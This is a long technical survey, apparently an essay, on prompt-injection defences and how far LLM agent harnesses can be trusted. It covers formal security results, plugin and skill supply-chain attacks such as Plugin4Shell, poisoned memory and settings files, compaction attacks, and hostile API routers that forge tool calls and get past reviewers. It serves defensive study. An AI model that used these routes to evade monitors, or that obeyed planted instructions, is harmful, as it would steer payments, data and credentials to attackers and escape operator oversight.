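The definition can accept an injection that leaks more than the agent's honest replies do. Suppose an agent tells a correspondent whether a guessed number equals a secret one, and an injection makes it send the secret itself. Each honest reply reveals only one bit, but for any two secrets, some guess makes the reference agent's replies differ, so the definition accepts the injection. Dongol adds a stricter version that rejects this injection by requiring that the emails sent to the reference agent not depend on the secrets.

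The main result, the fence theorem, is that an agent is relatively secure if its monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. This holds whatever the agent's plan and whichever instructions its model obeys, because the monitor silently denies each injected call. The call therefore changes nothing the attacker can see, and the reference agent can wait while it happens. The formal version, with all the case studies, is about 31,600 lines in Isabelle/HOL, a system that checks proofs mechanically.

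The theorem assumes that an injected instruction produces only one call, and that nothing that happens during the run, such as a secret the agent reads or an answer from the monitor, can change when the model obeys. It also assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. Dongol proves that an agent can leak if it withdraws the tool only after reading the untrusted email, because the model can make an injected call between the two steps.

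For the accounts agent, the fence would remove the payment tool as soon as the agent opened an invoice. The definition does not count this loss, because the reference agent loses the tool too. Under this definition, even a monitor that denies everything is relatively secure. The framework also covers only leaks, so an injection that sends $4,200 to the attacker without revealing any secret is outside its stated scope. The theorem can therefore help the company keep its ledger private, but it offers no protection against the theft attempted through the invoice.

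The proofs trust the planner, the interpreter, the monitor and the sources of trusted input. Dongol lists seven assumptions that a deployed runtime, which here means the harness, has to satisfy:

- Trusted execution: a trusted interpreter runs the plan, and the model cannot skip or alter a step.
- Complete mediation: the model reaches tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor.
- Mediated reads: untrusted content enters the context only after the monitor has allowed the read.
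- Silent denials: a refused request has no effect the attacker can see.
- Limited observation: the attacker sees neither the monitor's state nor the effects of the agent's internal steps.
- Fresh sessions: a new session clears everything the model retains from untrusted content.
- Trusted channels: the attacker cannot write to the sources of trusted input.

Some of these guarantees can fail even when the harness's code is intact. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders is not a trusted source. If displaying a reply to the user loads an image from the attacker's server, the attacker can observe a step that should be internal.

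### Guarantees that stop at the interface

Two other designs focus on the last check before an effect. *APEX* compiles the user's request into a contract before the agent reads anything untrusted. The contract records which effects the task permits and how the agent may derive each argument. For the invoice, it might permit one payment to the account that the supplier list gives for the named supplier. When the agent proposes a payment, APEX tries to rebuild every argument from the contract and the record of earlier tool calls, and refuses the payment if it cannot. It also plants decoy values where no legitimate step would pick them up, so a decoy in an argument shows that the agent used information it should have ignored.

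In the paper's own tests, APEX had an ASR of zero on AgentDojo and completed 86.6% of the tasks when there was no attack. Its guarantee covers effects that pass through interfaces registered in advance. It excludes harm that the contract permits, such as when the task is to reply to an email and the attacker influences only the content of the reply. The guarantee also assumes that a model-based agent chooses correctly when several values would satisfy the contract.

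*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses capabilities in the older sense. For each proposed call, a policy engine outside the model decides whether to issue a signed token for that action and resource, and a gateway verifies the token before the tool runs. In the paper's example banking policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and is good for one call. The engine also refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted text. A recipient the user has named passes this check, even if the name also appears in an untrusted invoice.

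Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao aim to confine a "compromised agent", meaning a model steered by planted content, to the authority in its tokens. They trust the policy engine, the wrapper around the tools, the gateway, the keys and the transport between them, and they assume that the adversary cannot bypass the mediated interface. If the accounts agent had a shell that could reach the bank's website outside that interface, neither AgentCap's guarantee nor APEX's would cover what the agent did there.

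### Removing one trusted part at a time

The trusted parts of these designs support different guarantees, and handing the adversary one part at a time shows which. The following is reasoning from the published designs, not a reported result. It uses a CaMeL-style accounts agent in NORMAL mode, whose payment policy accepts an account number only if the label shows that it came from the supplier list. Assume for now that isolation between the parts works, so that controlling one does not bring control of the next. The agent offers three guarantees:

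- Planned calls: the agent's tool calls are only those that the employee's request calls for.
- Account origin: no payment goes to an account number taken from the invoice.
- Ledger privacy: ledger data goes only to people who may read it.

| Part the adversary controls | Planned calls | Account origin | Ledger privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | falls | holds | falls, through branches |
| Interpreter | falls | falls | falls |
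| Label store | holds | falls | falls |
| Policy | holds | falls | falls |
| Wrapper of the email-reading tool | holds | falls | holds |
| Wrapper of the payment tool | falls | falls | falls for the data it receives |

The planner can become hostile without a break-in. As Tallam and Miller point out, CaMeL assumes that the user's message is benign. If an employee pastes the invoice's text into the request, the planner reads the attacker's words, and the attacker in effect writes the plan. If that plan contains the attacker's account number as a constant, the number is labeled as coming from the plan, and the policy blocks the payment. A looser policy that accepted any trusted value would allow the payment, because the harness treats the request and the plan as trusted. The labels also stop the plan from copying the ledger into an email, but a hostile plan can still leak the ledger by testing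 it one bit at a time and sending a harmless-looking constant for each result.

A hostile interpreter can skip steps, add calls and invent labels, so no guarantee that depends on labels holds. The original supplier-list check might still work if it runs outside the interpreter, because it compares the account number with the list and ignores where the number came from. Origin checks can express more policies than value checks, but they require trusting more of the harness.

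An adversary who controls the label store can mark an account number from the invoice as one from the supplier list, or mark the ledger as public. In CaMeL, this doesn't affect the plan, because the planner finished before the invoice arrived. FIDES is more fragile here because its harness uses labels to decide what to hide from the planner. An invoice labelled as trusted goes straight into the planner's context, and the adversary can then influence every later call.

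If the adversary controls the policy, the labels stay accurate but nothing acts on them. The planned payment goes out with whatever account number the quarantined model supplied. Experiments with the check switched off give some idea of its importance, although a missing check is not quite the same as a hostile one. In tests by Costa and colleagues, FIDES without policy checks allowed 21 real injections because nothing stopped the planner from opening the hidden variables and carrying on. The basic planner allowed 152. In *APEX*, removing the contract check raised the attack success rate on ASB from zero to 57.6%, close to the 59.8% of an agent with no defence.

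A mistaken policy can have the same result as a hostile one. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge that their policy review tools cannot compensate for a policy that permits too much or trusts the wrong source.

The damage a hostile tool wrapper can do depends on the tool. The email reader's wrapper assigns the first label to everything it returns, so it can mislabel the invoice as part of the supplier list, but it cannot make a payment. The payment wrapper acts after every check has passed, so it can accept an approved payment to the supplier and send the $4,200 somewhere else. The harness's log will still show the approved call.

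A real harness may not separate these parts. If the interpreter, labels, policy and wrappers are code in one process, an adversary who controls that process controls all of them, and every guarantee in the table fails. SecureClaw, by contrast, is designed to keep its main guarantees when the agent's runtime is hostile.

### The case for trusting the harness

People who build these defences can reasonably reply that every guarantee depends on trusting something, and that the harness is a good choice. It is conventional software, so engineers can read the code, sign the version they reviewed, and run it under an account that no other program can write to. They can sign a model's weights too, but they cannot read the weights to predict what the model will do with the next invoice. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao make a similar argument for keeping policies and labels in explicit configuration, where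 a person can review them. Their analyser found that inconsistent rules in their own banking policy had made one capability impossible to obtain.

Fixing the harness also makes it possible to prove a guarantee for every model at once, which is probably the stronger argument for doing so. The fence theorem holds whichever instructions the model obeys, including ones nobody has thought of. Testing cannot establish that, and Dongol cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences. Assuming a trusted harness also suits prompt injection, which anyone can attempt by sending a company an invoice. An adversary who already runs code inside the harness can use the banking credential directly and doesn't need prompt injection.

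The software can be harder to review in practice than this suggests. CaMeL needs a policy function for each tool, and Tallam and Miller warn that an organisation with hundreds of tools will end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They also say that programs in CaMeL's subset of Python are hard to analyse without running them. Dongol's theorem is about a mathematical model of a harness, so somebody still has to show that the running code satisfies the seven assumptions.

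More effort could fix those problems, but the case itself fails when something the adversary can reach can change what the harness runs or relies on, and nothing outside the adversary's control checks the change. R(A) then overlaps T(G), and a proof that assumed an honest harness no longer applies. Review and signing help only with the files they cover, and the labels, supplier list, policies and settings may change after the engineers have signed the code. In the accounts agent with the writable settings file, the harness would still have a valid signature when it loaded the attacker's helper program, because the shell had changed only the settings.

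## When plugins, memory or settings bring the adversary inside

In the threat model for the accounts agent with the writable settings file, the adversary controlled only one email, but the shell, an ordinary feature, let the adversary get from that email into the harness. Most harnesses have several features that could do the same. Users install plugins, the harness saves notes and summaries for later sessions, and the agent edits files that the harness reads when it starts. Calling the harness trusted therefore implies that each of these is trustworthy too, which is often wrong.

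### What an installed extension may do

In August 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and three other companies published Agent Plugins 1.0, a common format for packaging extensions. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a package can hold skills and MCP server configurations. A skill is a file of instructions for the model, sometimes with scripts. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard, and may run on the user's machine or someone else's. Some harnesses also load extension code directly into their own process.

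The adversary controls the text of a malicious skill, just as with the invoice, but the harness presents the skill's text as guidance to follow. Vaughan reports that Yang and colleagues tested 2,826 malicious skill files, which succeeded about 96% of the time on Google's Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% of the time on Qwen Code.

An adversary who supplies a malicious tool controls code that runs on the user's machine. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a tool usually cannot see the user's request or the earlier steps unless the agent passes them as arguments. But it inherits the agent's access to files, which often include the agent's memory, document collection and credentials. A currency converter that receives only an amount and two currency codes could still read the banking credential if the harness keeps it in a file that the account running the converter can open.

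Hu and colleagues list 13 things a malicious tool might do, including stealing those files, planting false records in memory, downloading more code and encrypting the disk. They had commercial coding models write such tools for an average of one to three cents each. They built 1,300 purely malicious tools and hid malicious functions in 5,727 real ones. The scanners they tested, including some made for agent tools, missed many malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that an extension is safe. Scanners that read source code cannot examine a tool that its supplier runs on a remote server without releasing the code.

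### Why an in-process adapter is not "partially trusted"

The exposure is greatest when the extension shares a process with the harness. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) tested HCP, a runtime that checks each tool call against stored permissions. "Runtime" here means the policy engine, permissions, data store and task machinery, which together make up the harness without the model. HCP stopped all 18 attacks in the main test and completed all 25 legitimate workflows.

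HCP reaches each tool through an adapter, which is code that runs in the same process. It relies on the adapter to correctly declare which permissions a call needs and identify the resource the call will touch. It also passes the adapter an object belonging to the runtime, so a malicious adapter could call internal functions or alter shared data. Liu therefore excludes malicious same-process adapters from the threat model, and writes that calling one "partially trusted" would "obscure the assumption on which enforcement depends".

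Calling an adapter "partially trusted" suggests a limit on what it can do, but some component has to enforce that limit, and nothing inside the adapter's process does. People who use the phrase may only mean that they have looked at the code and think it is probably fine, but the same guarantees fail if they are wrong.

The phrase would describe a real limit if the adapter ran as a separate program and the operating system let it open only one folder.

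Declaring an extension out of scope does not limit what it can do, either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. According to the firm Pillar Security, a malicious remote MCP server could run code on a developer's Windows machine while the server and OpenCode were setting up a login. Pillar reported the flaw at the end of August 2026. About a month later, the company behind OpenCode replied that malicious MCP servers were "outside their threat model". Pillar says the company also fixed the flaw in version 1.18.33 on 28 September without publishing a security advisory.

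Maintainers may reasonably limit what they promise to defend against. But a user who accepts that limit has to count every connected server as part of the trusted computing base (TCB), and few people adding a server to a coding agent would guess that.

### Plugin4Shell

To defend against extensions that turn malicious after review, plugin marketplaces pin each plugin to one reviewed version, using a 40-character hash that identifies an exact snapshot of the code. The developer can keep changing the repository, but the agent should still install the reviewed snapshot. An adversary who controls the repository would then be unable to get altered code into the harness.

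On 17 September 2026, researchers at the security firm AIR published a flaw in this defence, which they named Plugin4Shell. Constantin (2026) reports in *Plugin4Shell* that four coding agents asked for the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code, and the agent would still report a clean install at the pin. The hash was sound, but without that check the pin could not protect users from a hostile repository, which was its purpose.

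According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, an adversary could get control of a repository by publishing a useful plugin and changing it later, or by taking over someone else's. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so the substituted code could reach an installed plugin without any action by the user. AIR says a plugin it built for earlier research spread to more than 26,000 agents before its removal. It also says it found 925 skills in active use that had been hijacked from their original maintainers and reached 134,000 agents.

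AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told the vendors in June. The press reports of September gave this status:

| Agent | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex (OpenAI) | fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot (Microsoft) | no fix released |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | no fix planned, because Google is retiring it |

Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to Antigravity, a newer agent without this pinning system. GitHub says its own platform blocks the misleading names the attack needs, according to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. The researchers reply that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere. These statements can both be true, in which case GitHub protects Copilot users whose plugins all come from its platform, even though the agent itself still checks nothing.

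These accounts rest mainly on AIR's own report. AIR has a plugin marketplace and a filter to promote, so its figures for how far such attacks could spread deserve some caution. It says that neither product's customers were affected. The evidence for the missing check is stronger, since two vendors shipped fixes after the disclosure and GitHub's reported reply concerns where the attack works.

A short check fixes this. After fetching the code, the agent compares what is on the disk with the pin and stops if they differ. As Help Net Security notes, this check has to be in the agent, so no marketplace can guarantee it on its own.

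### Saved text that later becomes an instruction

An adversary who supplies no code can still get text into files that the harness later treats as its own. Tan, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control*, first tested whether ordinary prompt injection still worked. They ran GPT-5.4 without defences on a subset of AgentDojo covering all four of its settings, and no attack succeeded. A small run on InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions, gave the same result.

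These zeros come from one model and two benchmarks from 2024, so they don't show that new models are immune. Tan and colleagues point out that neither benchmark requires the attacker to save a rule in a file and have the agent later use it as ordinary working material, so they built ClawTrojan, which does.

The attacker in ClawTrojan controls outside content that the agent reads, but not the user's or operator's prompts, the installed skills or the model's weights. Threat models that trust the harness usually place the attacker there. In one of the paper's examples, the attack is split between two files, neither of which looks like an attack when read alone. A project note says that release reports need a short diagnostic block, and a configuration file later defines that block as text copied from a private notes file. When the user asks for a release report, the agent copies the private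 text into a shared document.

ClawTrojan has 339 attack samples and 23 harmless or borderline ones, set in a simulated workspace modelled on the OpenClaw agent. With GPT-5.4 and no defence, 95.5% of the attack steps succeeded, and in 89.1% of the samples, every malicious step succeeded.

The gap between 0% and 95.5% partly reflects how the researchers chose the samples. While building the benchmark, they ran the samples on GPT-5.4, the model with the high rate, and repaired those that failed to produce the intended result. The rates were still 90.1% on GLM-5.1 and 88.0% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each step also starts from its own prepared copy of the workspace, which may contain a poisoned file that the agent under test never wrote. The results are therefore good evidence that agents act on poisoned files, but weaker evidence of how often an outsider could complete a whole attack, starting from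 the first email.

Five of the six existing defences in the comparison left the rate between 88.7% and 94.3%. An adaptation of CaMeL brought it down to 74.3%, although an adaptation to a file workspace is weak evidence about the original design. The researchers' own defence, DASGuard, reduced it to 15.8%. DASGuard checks each file write or tool call before it takes effect:

1. It labels content by source. Text from the user and the system is trusted, while outside content is not.
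2. It looks for passages that work as instructions and are about to enter a sensitive place, such as memory, a policy file or a skill.
3. It checks whether trusted text clearly authorises the passage.
4. It then allows the operation, blocks it, or saves a version with the passage removed or marked as unverified.

Removing the source labels raised the attack success rate back to 92.7%, close to the rate with no defence. Knowing where a passage came from therefore mattered far more than recognising suspicious wording. DASGuard also interfered with 13.0% of the 92 harmless steps, compared with 1.1% for the undefended agent. The paper leaves testing against attackers who know about DASGuard to future work.

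Such an attacker might exploit a gap in DASGuard's labelling. DASGuard treats text already in the workspace as clean unless it overlaps with something flagged before. If the detector misses a planted rule when it is written to a file, DASGuard therefore treats the rule as clean when the agent reads it back.

### When the harness shortens the conversation

The harness also creates stored text. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a session gets long, the harness has a model summarise the earlier turns and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) studied how compaction affects defences that work out an agent's permissions from the user's request, in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*.

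Progent, one such defence, has a model read the latest user message before any tool runs and write a policy listing the permitted tools and arguments. Ordinary code then enforces the policy on every call. This design assumes that the user wrote the latest user message. But in all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded (100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex), the harness inserted the summary as a user message. If the summary quotes a stranger's document, that text becomes part of the message Progent reads to find the user's request.

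In one experiment, the user gives the agent a landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice comes from the attacker and states a different account number, but contains no instructions. The session is then compacted into a summary, and the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent. Policies written from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases, or 91%. The figure was 59% when a stronger model wrote the policies, and zero when the user's own words replaced the summary. An agent acting under a policy written from the summary paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

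Progent's own integrations write the policy once, at the start of a session, and a later summary cannot change it. Fei and colleagues had Progent write a new policy for every request, because the agent completed a second task in only 7 of 60 sessions with a fixed policy, against 41 of 60 with a new one. The failure therefore occurred in a more useful configuration that they set up themselves, although the products do place the summary where the test placed it. This attack cannot change the accounts agent's supplier list, because nothing in the conversation feeds into the list.

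A better summariser would help only up to a point. Recent models marked the attacker's account as suspect in 219 of 220 summaries that kept it, when it arrived inside an instruction. When it arrived as data, they mostly left it unmarked. Fei and colleagues prove that this weakness has a general cause. Consider a record, such as a notice, that contains an account number:

- P_L is the probability distribution of everything the authorising system reads when a legitimate source wrote the record, and P_A is the distribution when the attacker wrote it.
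- p_L and p_A are the probabilities that the system permits a payment to the account in the record, in those two cases.

If the system sees only text, with no separate evidence of who wrote which part, then:

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. The bound holds because the system's decision depends only on the text, so the system cannot distinguish the two cases better than the text allows. If a forged notice follows the same form as genuine ones and its account number looks just as ordinary, the distance is zero, and the system permits the forged account exactly as often as a genuine one. With a good forgery of a supplier's letter about a change of bank, the distance could be close to zero.

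Under the paper's remedy, the agent still works from the summary after compaction, but the authorising system works from the user's original messages. The harness attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives. At compaction, it copies those messages word for word and tags the complete list in order. Before writing a policy, the authorising system checks all the tags and confirms that no message is missing. If a check fails, it permits nothing.

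In 40 attacked episodes with this gate, no attacker action completed while the agent read the summary. Eight further attacks aimed at the gate itself could only make it deny everything. The agent completed 19 of the 40 tasks when the harness delivered the summary as a tool result, compared with 27 without compaction.

Two limits remain. If the user asks the agent to pay whatever account the notice gives, the bound applies again, because the user's request doesn't specify the account. The keys for the tags are also stored in the harness process, which the paper assumes no adversary can enter. A malicious plugin loaded into that process could take the keys and tag its own messages as the user's.

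OpenAI has made a simpler change to Guardian, the component that reviews Codex's actions. Since 15 October 2026, Guardian has attributed compaction summaries to the assistant instead of the user. Fei and colleagues built a filter on the same principle, and it let through the same text as their gate while the messages stayed within one process. When the messages went through a session or memory file that the agent could write to, the filter accepted copied and altered records that the gate refused.

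### Settings and the rest of the life cycle

An adversary can get in through settings files even when the user has to approve each edit. @IT's *VS Codeでプロンプトインジェクションを可能にする3つの脆弱性 GitHubが対策とともに解説* (2025) relays GitHub's account of a flaw, since fixed, in the agent mode of Copilot Chat for the code editor VS Code. The agent wrote each change to disk before the editor asked the user whether to keep or undo it. VS Code reloads its settings and MCP configuration whenever those files change, so the new settings took effect before the user answered. An MCP configuration can name a program to start, so such an edit could run code.

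Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, tested this kind of attack alongside others. Their benchmark divides the work of a harness into six phases. The examples here apply the phases to the accounts agent:

| Phase | What the harness does | Possible attack on the accounts agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harness Configuration | sets up connections, credentials and policies | a setup guide recommends turning off the supplier check |
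| Capability Extension | installs, updates and authorises extensions | a currency converter asks for access to the ledger |
| Runtime Operation | processes emails, web pages and tool results | an invoice contains a hidden instruction |
| State Persistence | saves memory, preferences and policies | the agent saves false bank details as a supplier preference |
| Action Control | authorises payments, deletions and messages | an email claims that a director has approved the payment |
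| Incident Recovery | investigates and repairs a compromise | a forged report advises keeping the attacker's access |

The attacker controls the content or metadata of what the harness processes, and can supply extensions, configuration text and recovery information through normal channels. It cannot call trusted tools or change protected state directly. Each of the 128 cases pairs a harmless task with a planted instruction and uses three fixed user messages. The researchers ran every case three times on 14 combinations of model and harness, with simulated services and no real network access.

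The attack success rate ranged from 12.6% to 80.9%, while the agents completed between 75.0% and 97.6% of the harmless tasks. On each of the three harnesses, Harness Configuration had the highest attack success rate, averaged over the four models that ran on all three. Bai and colleagues explain that these attacks often changed a security setting within a workflow the user had authorised. An agent setting up a connection is supposed to edit settings, so such an edit is not in itself a warning sign.

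The success rate of attacks on the model GLM-5.2 varied greatly with the harness. It was 54.7% on OpenClaw, 23.8% on Hermes and 12.6% on Nanobot. The researchers suggest that the rates differ because the harnesses present sources and permissions to the model differently, but they did not isolate the cause.

Agents often noticed an attack but didn't stop it. On OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 identified a specific risk in 92.2% of runs, including many in which the attack then succeeded. During Incident Recovery, some agents correctly identified contaminated state but failed to remove the malicious skills, access tokens or policies.

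*HarnessRisk* also measures persistence, or how often the adversary's influence remained in stored state after the run. This is the most important figure for deciding whether an adversary who started outside is now inside. GLM-5.2 on Nanobot had the lowest attack success rate of any combination, but its persistence rate was 18.8%, higher than both its attack success rate and GLM-5.2's persistence rate on OpenClaw. An operator who chose a combination by attack success alone would have missed this. The persistence figures are less certain, however. GPT-5.4 judged every run, and its verdicts matched human labels on persistence in 84.3% of a sample and automatic checks on attack success in 89.7%.

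### Restoring the boundary

Running an extension as a separate program removes the direct route into the harness, provided the program has its own user account and can open only the files it needs. The currency converter then could not read the banking credential or replace the harness's code. The harness still has to treat whatever the converter returns as hostile. In the OpenCode case, the malicious server ran on another machine but could still run code on the developer's machine because the agent mishandled what the server sent.

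A separate adapter can still misreport the data it handles. In Liu's tests with real MCP servers, every configuration released a secret when the secret's label was missing or wrong. So where possible, the harness should determine for itself what a call will access. It could extract the one figure that needs converting from the ledger and pass only that figure to the converter.

Checking versions blocks the Plugin4Shell route if the agent checks after every fetch, including background updates, and before any fetched code runs. The check shows only that the code matches what somebody reviewed. A hidden function that the reviewer missed will still pass, and the results in *MalTool* suggest that reviewers who rely on scanners will miss some. The agent has no code to compare for a tool on a remote server, so a threat model should assume that whoever runs the server controls the tool.

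The remaining rule forbids writing anything derived from outside content to a control file. Control files include the settings, the supplier list, skill instructions, saved sessions, and any memory or project file that the harness loads as instructions. The operating system can enforce the rule by denying every tool the agent can call write access to these files. Asking the user to approve each edit is weaker, as the VS Code flaw showed.

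The rule makes agents less useful, because they benefit from keeping notes on what they have read. A harness can allow notes if it always labels them as untrusted when it loads them and never takes permissions from them. The accounts agent could then save a note that a supplier claims to have changed banks. The supplier list would change only after someone in finance had phoned the supplier and entered the new account through a program the agent cannot run.

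## When the model connection or the host machine is hostile

An adversary can defeat a harness without changing any of its files. At step 2 of its loop, the accounts agent sends its context to a model, usually over a network, and at step 3 it acts on whatever comes back. Anyone who runs a service between the agent and the model can forge the model's reply. Anyone who controls the host machine can use its operating system to read the harness's memory, take the banking credential and skip the check at step 4.

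### What an API router can see and change

Many agents reach their models through an API router, a service that offers models from several providers at one address. The router gives each customer a key, picks one of the provider accounts it manages, attaches that account's key, forwards the request and records the usage for billing. Developers can then switch models without changing anything else. LiteLLM, the most widely used open-source router, has been downloaded over 240 million times from Docker Hub alone, according to Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*

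TLS, the protocol behind https addresses, encrypts data between the two ends of a session. With a router, the harness's session ends at the router, which decrypts the request and encrypts it again in a second session to the provider. The reply returns the same way. The router therefore holds the whole exchange as plain text, even though TLS works as intended in both sessions. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, note that the agent cannot tell from outside whether it received the provider's reply or a substitute.

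The accounts agent's router would receive the invoice, the employee's request and any ledger entries in the context. It would not receive the banking credential, which the harness sends to the bank over a separate connection, unless a tool had printed the credential into the context. The router could also replace the model's reply with its own tool call. Unlike prompt injection, this attack doesn't require the model to follow the attacker's instructions, so training the model to resist injections would not prevent it.

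The context and the model's output are in R(A) from the start. If the settings are protected and the shell is confined, the supplier-list guarantee still holds, as it does against prompt injection, but it still doesn't prevent wrong amounts or payments to the wrong supplier on the list. A CaMeL-style agent loses more protection, because the adversary can write the plan, which the design treats as trusted. The labels also protect the ledger less than they seem to, because any ledger data sent to the quarantined model passes through the router. The router's operator therefore belongs among that data's permitted readers, which is easy to forget when writing the policy.

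### Routers in the wild

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 428 routers to find out how often this happens. They bought access to 28 through Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones (2.1% of the sample) injected malicious code into tool calls. Seventeen routers used Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a wallet whose private key had passed through it.

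Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes two routers that tampered only under certain conditions. One began only after 50 requests, and the other affected only sessions that ran commands without asking the user. A test of the first router with 49 requests would have missed the tampering. Credential copying also goes unnoticed until somebody uses the credentials. The counts are therefore best read as minimums for these routers. They are weak evidence about routers in general, because the researchers sampled resale shops and free services, not the gateways that large companies run for themselves.

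An honest operator may not be enough either, because a request can pass through several routers before it reaches a provider, and any of them can change a tool call without the others detecting it. The customer usually knows only the first router. Liu and colleagues set up weakly protected relays as decoys, which soon carried other people's traffic, including 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex. Those sessions exposed 99 credentials, and 401 of the sessions were running commands without approval.

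Running the router in-house removes the outside operator, but the router software itself can still be compromised. Fu and colleagues report that in March 2026 someone released two malicious versions of LiteLLM that harvested credentials and wallets.

### What coding agents do with an altered reply

In July 2026, Fu and colleagues tested whether Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode act on what bad routers send, which a count of those routers does not measure. They recorded the provider's replies while each agent worked on a real software bug, then replayed the recording with one reply altered. Any difference in the agent's actions could then be attributed to the alteration. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand and tried each on three bugs, giving 1,200 runs per configuration.

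They altered the replies in four ways:

- Replace the whole reply with the malicious call.
- Add the malicious call after the legitimate ones.
- Insert the call and rewrite the surrounding explanation to match.
- Generate a new reply with the same model, blending its normal word choices with those it makes when told to include the malicious call.

None of the agents blocked any of the injected calls before execution, whichever method the router used. This is unsurprising in the most permissive modes, which approve everything, but the stricter modes also blocked none, which is more informative. Fu and colleagues explain that Claude Code's planning mode relied on a prompt to keep the model from making changes, and that prompt does not constrain a router that writes the reply itself. Some modes had a second model review each action, but the review requests went through the same router. The study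 left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions, so its results do not cover human approval.

The developer might not notice anything wrong. In a comparison of four models under Claude Code, replacing one reply reduced the share of tasks completed by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, and the agent usually still fixed the bug.

Fu and colleagues then added two defences to Claude Code. A list of permitted web domains and software packages blocked between 31% and 44% of the malicious calls. A reviewing model, reached without going through the router, blocked between 39% and 64%, depending on the reviewer and the kind of alteration. Between 9% and 53% of the calls the reviewers blocked were legitimate. File edits, which made up 49 of the 400 malicious calls, never triggered a review.

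The percentages come from three bugs, with each combination run once, so they may not carry over to other work. The weakness of the defences is more likely to apply elsewhere, because a coding agent has legitimate reasons to run almost any command, and a reviewer who sees only the altered call cannot compare it with the one the model produced. The accounts agent's supplier list avoids both problems.

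### Sealing the router

Xie and colleagues propose AEGIS, a router whose operator cannot read or change the traffic. The part that handles plain text runs in an enclave, an area the hardware isolates so that even the operating system outside cannot read or modify it. Their prototype uses Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The hardware also computes a cryptographic hash of the exact program loaded into the enclave (the measurement) and signs a statement containing it (the attestation).

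The enclave does only three jobs. It ends the client's TLS session, relays the request and reply unchanged, and holds the list of addresses to which it may send requests. Customer accounts, billing and the choice of provider account stay on the operator's ordinary machine, which AEGIS treats as hostile. A request goes through these steps:

1. The operator publishes the enclave's source code, with a signed record of its measurement in a public log that nobody can quietly rewrite.
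2. The client reviews the source, builds it independently and confirms that the measurement is the same. It saves this value. It repeats this step only when the enclave's code changes.
3. At the start of a session, a small program on the client's machine, the sidecar, sends the enclave a fresh random number. The enclave returns an attestation that includes the measurement, the random number and a hash of the certificate for its TLS session.
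4. The sidecar checks the hardware maker's signature, compares all three values with what it expects and confirms that debugging is off. If any check fails, it sends nothing.
5. The sidecar sends the request. The operator's machine tells the enclave which provider to use by name and supplies the provider's key, and the enclave looks up the address in its own list.
6. The enclave forwards the request and returns the reply byte for byte. It reports only usage figures to the operator's machine, such as token counts, status and timing.

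The random number stops the operator from replaying an old attestation. The certificate stops the operator from showing the client a real enclave's attestation while terminating the TLS session somewhere else. The client also checks the attestation before sending the request. With some other attested gateways, the client can verify a signature only after the reply arrives. By then the operator could already have read the request, and an agent may have acted on the first part of a streamed reply.

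In the paper's tests, all four kinds of attack in its threat model worked against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. At the median, AEGIS added 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, of which 2.0 milliseconds came from the enclave and its checks. The delay was longer for large requests, with a median of 183 milliseconds for 4 megabytes. Opening a session added 12 milliseconds. A model call takes about a second, so the delay would hardly matter for invoices.

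The client still has to trust the enclave hardware and its maker's signing keys, the sidecar, the authorities that issue web certificates, and its own review of the source. The threat model excludes physical attacks on the hardware and attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as memory access patterns. It also assumes that the provider and model are honest. The operator can still refuse service and see the size and timing of messages. Xie and colleagues warn that size and timing are enough to reconstruct text from some streamed replies, and that a router operator is especially well placed to do it.

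A company that uses one provider can avoid most of this by connecting to it directly. AEGIS is for those who want a router's convenience without having to trust its operator.

### When the host is hostile

AEGIS cannot help if the accounts agent runs on the hostile machine. An adversary who controls that machine can read the invoice before the sidecar encrypts it, change the reply after the sidecar decrypts it, edit the supplier list, and use the banking credential. A check can withstand this adversary only if it runs on a different machine.

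Two recent papers on agents that use supercomputers move checks off the machine running the agent. Such an agent can start a job on thousands of processors with one command, under its user's authority. In *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, Metere (2026) assumes that someone may have taken over the agent's machine: "Any control that lives only on this host is assumed lost." This includes the design's own launch gate, ordinary code that compares each command with a policy before a job starts. In one test, the gate refused all 24 forbidden launches and allowed all 108 legitimate ones, but those results depend on the host not being compromised.

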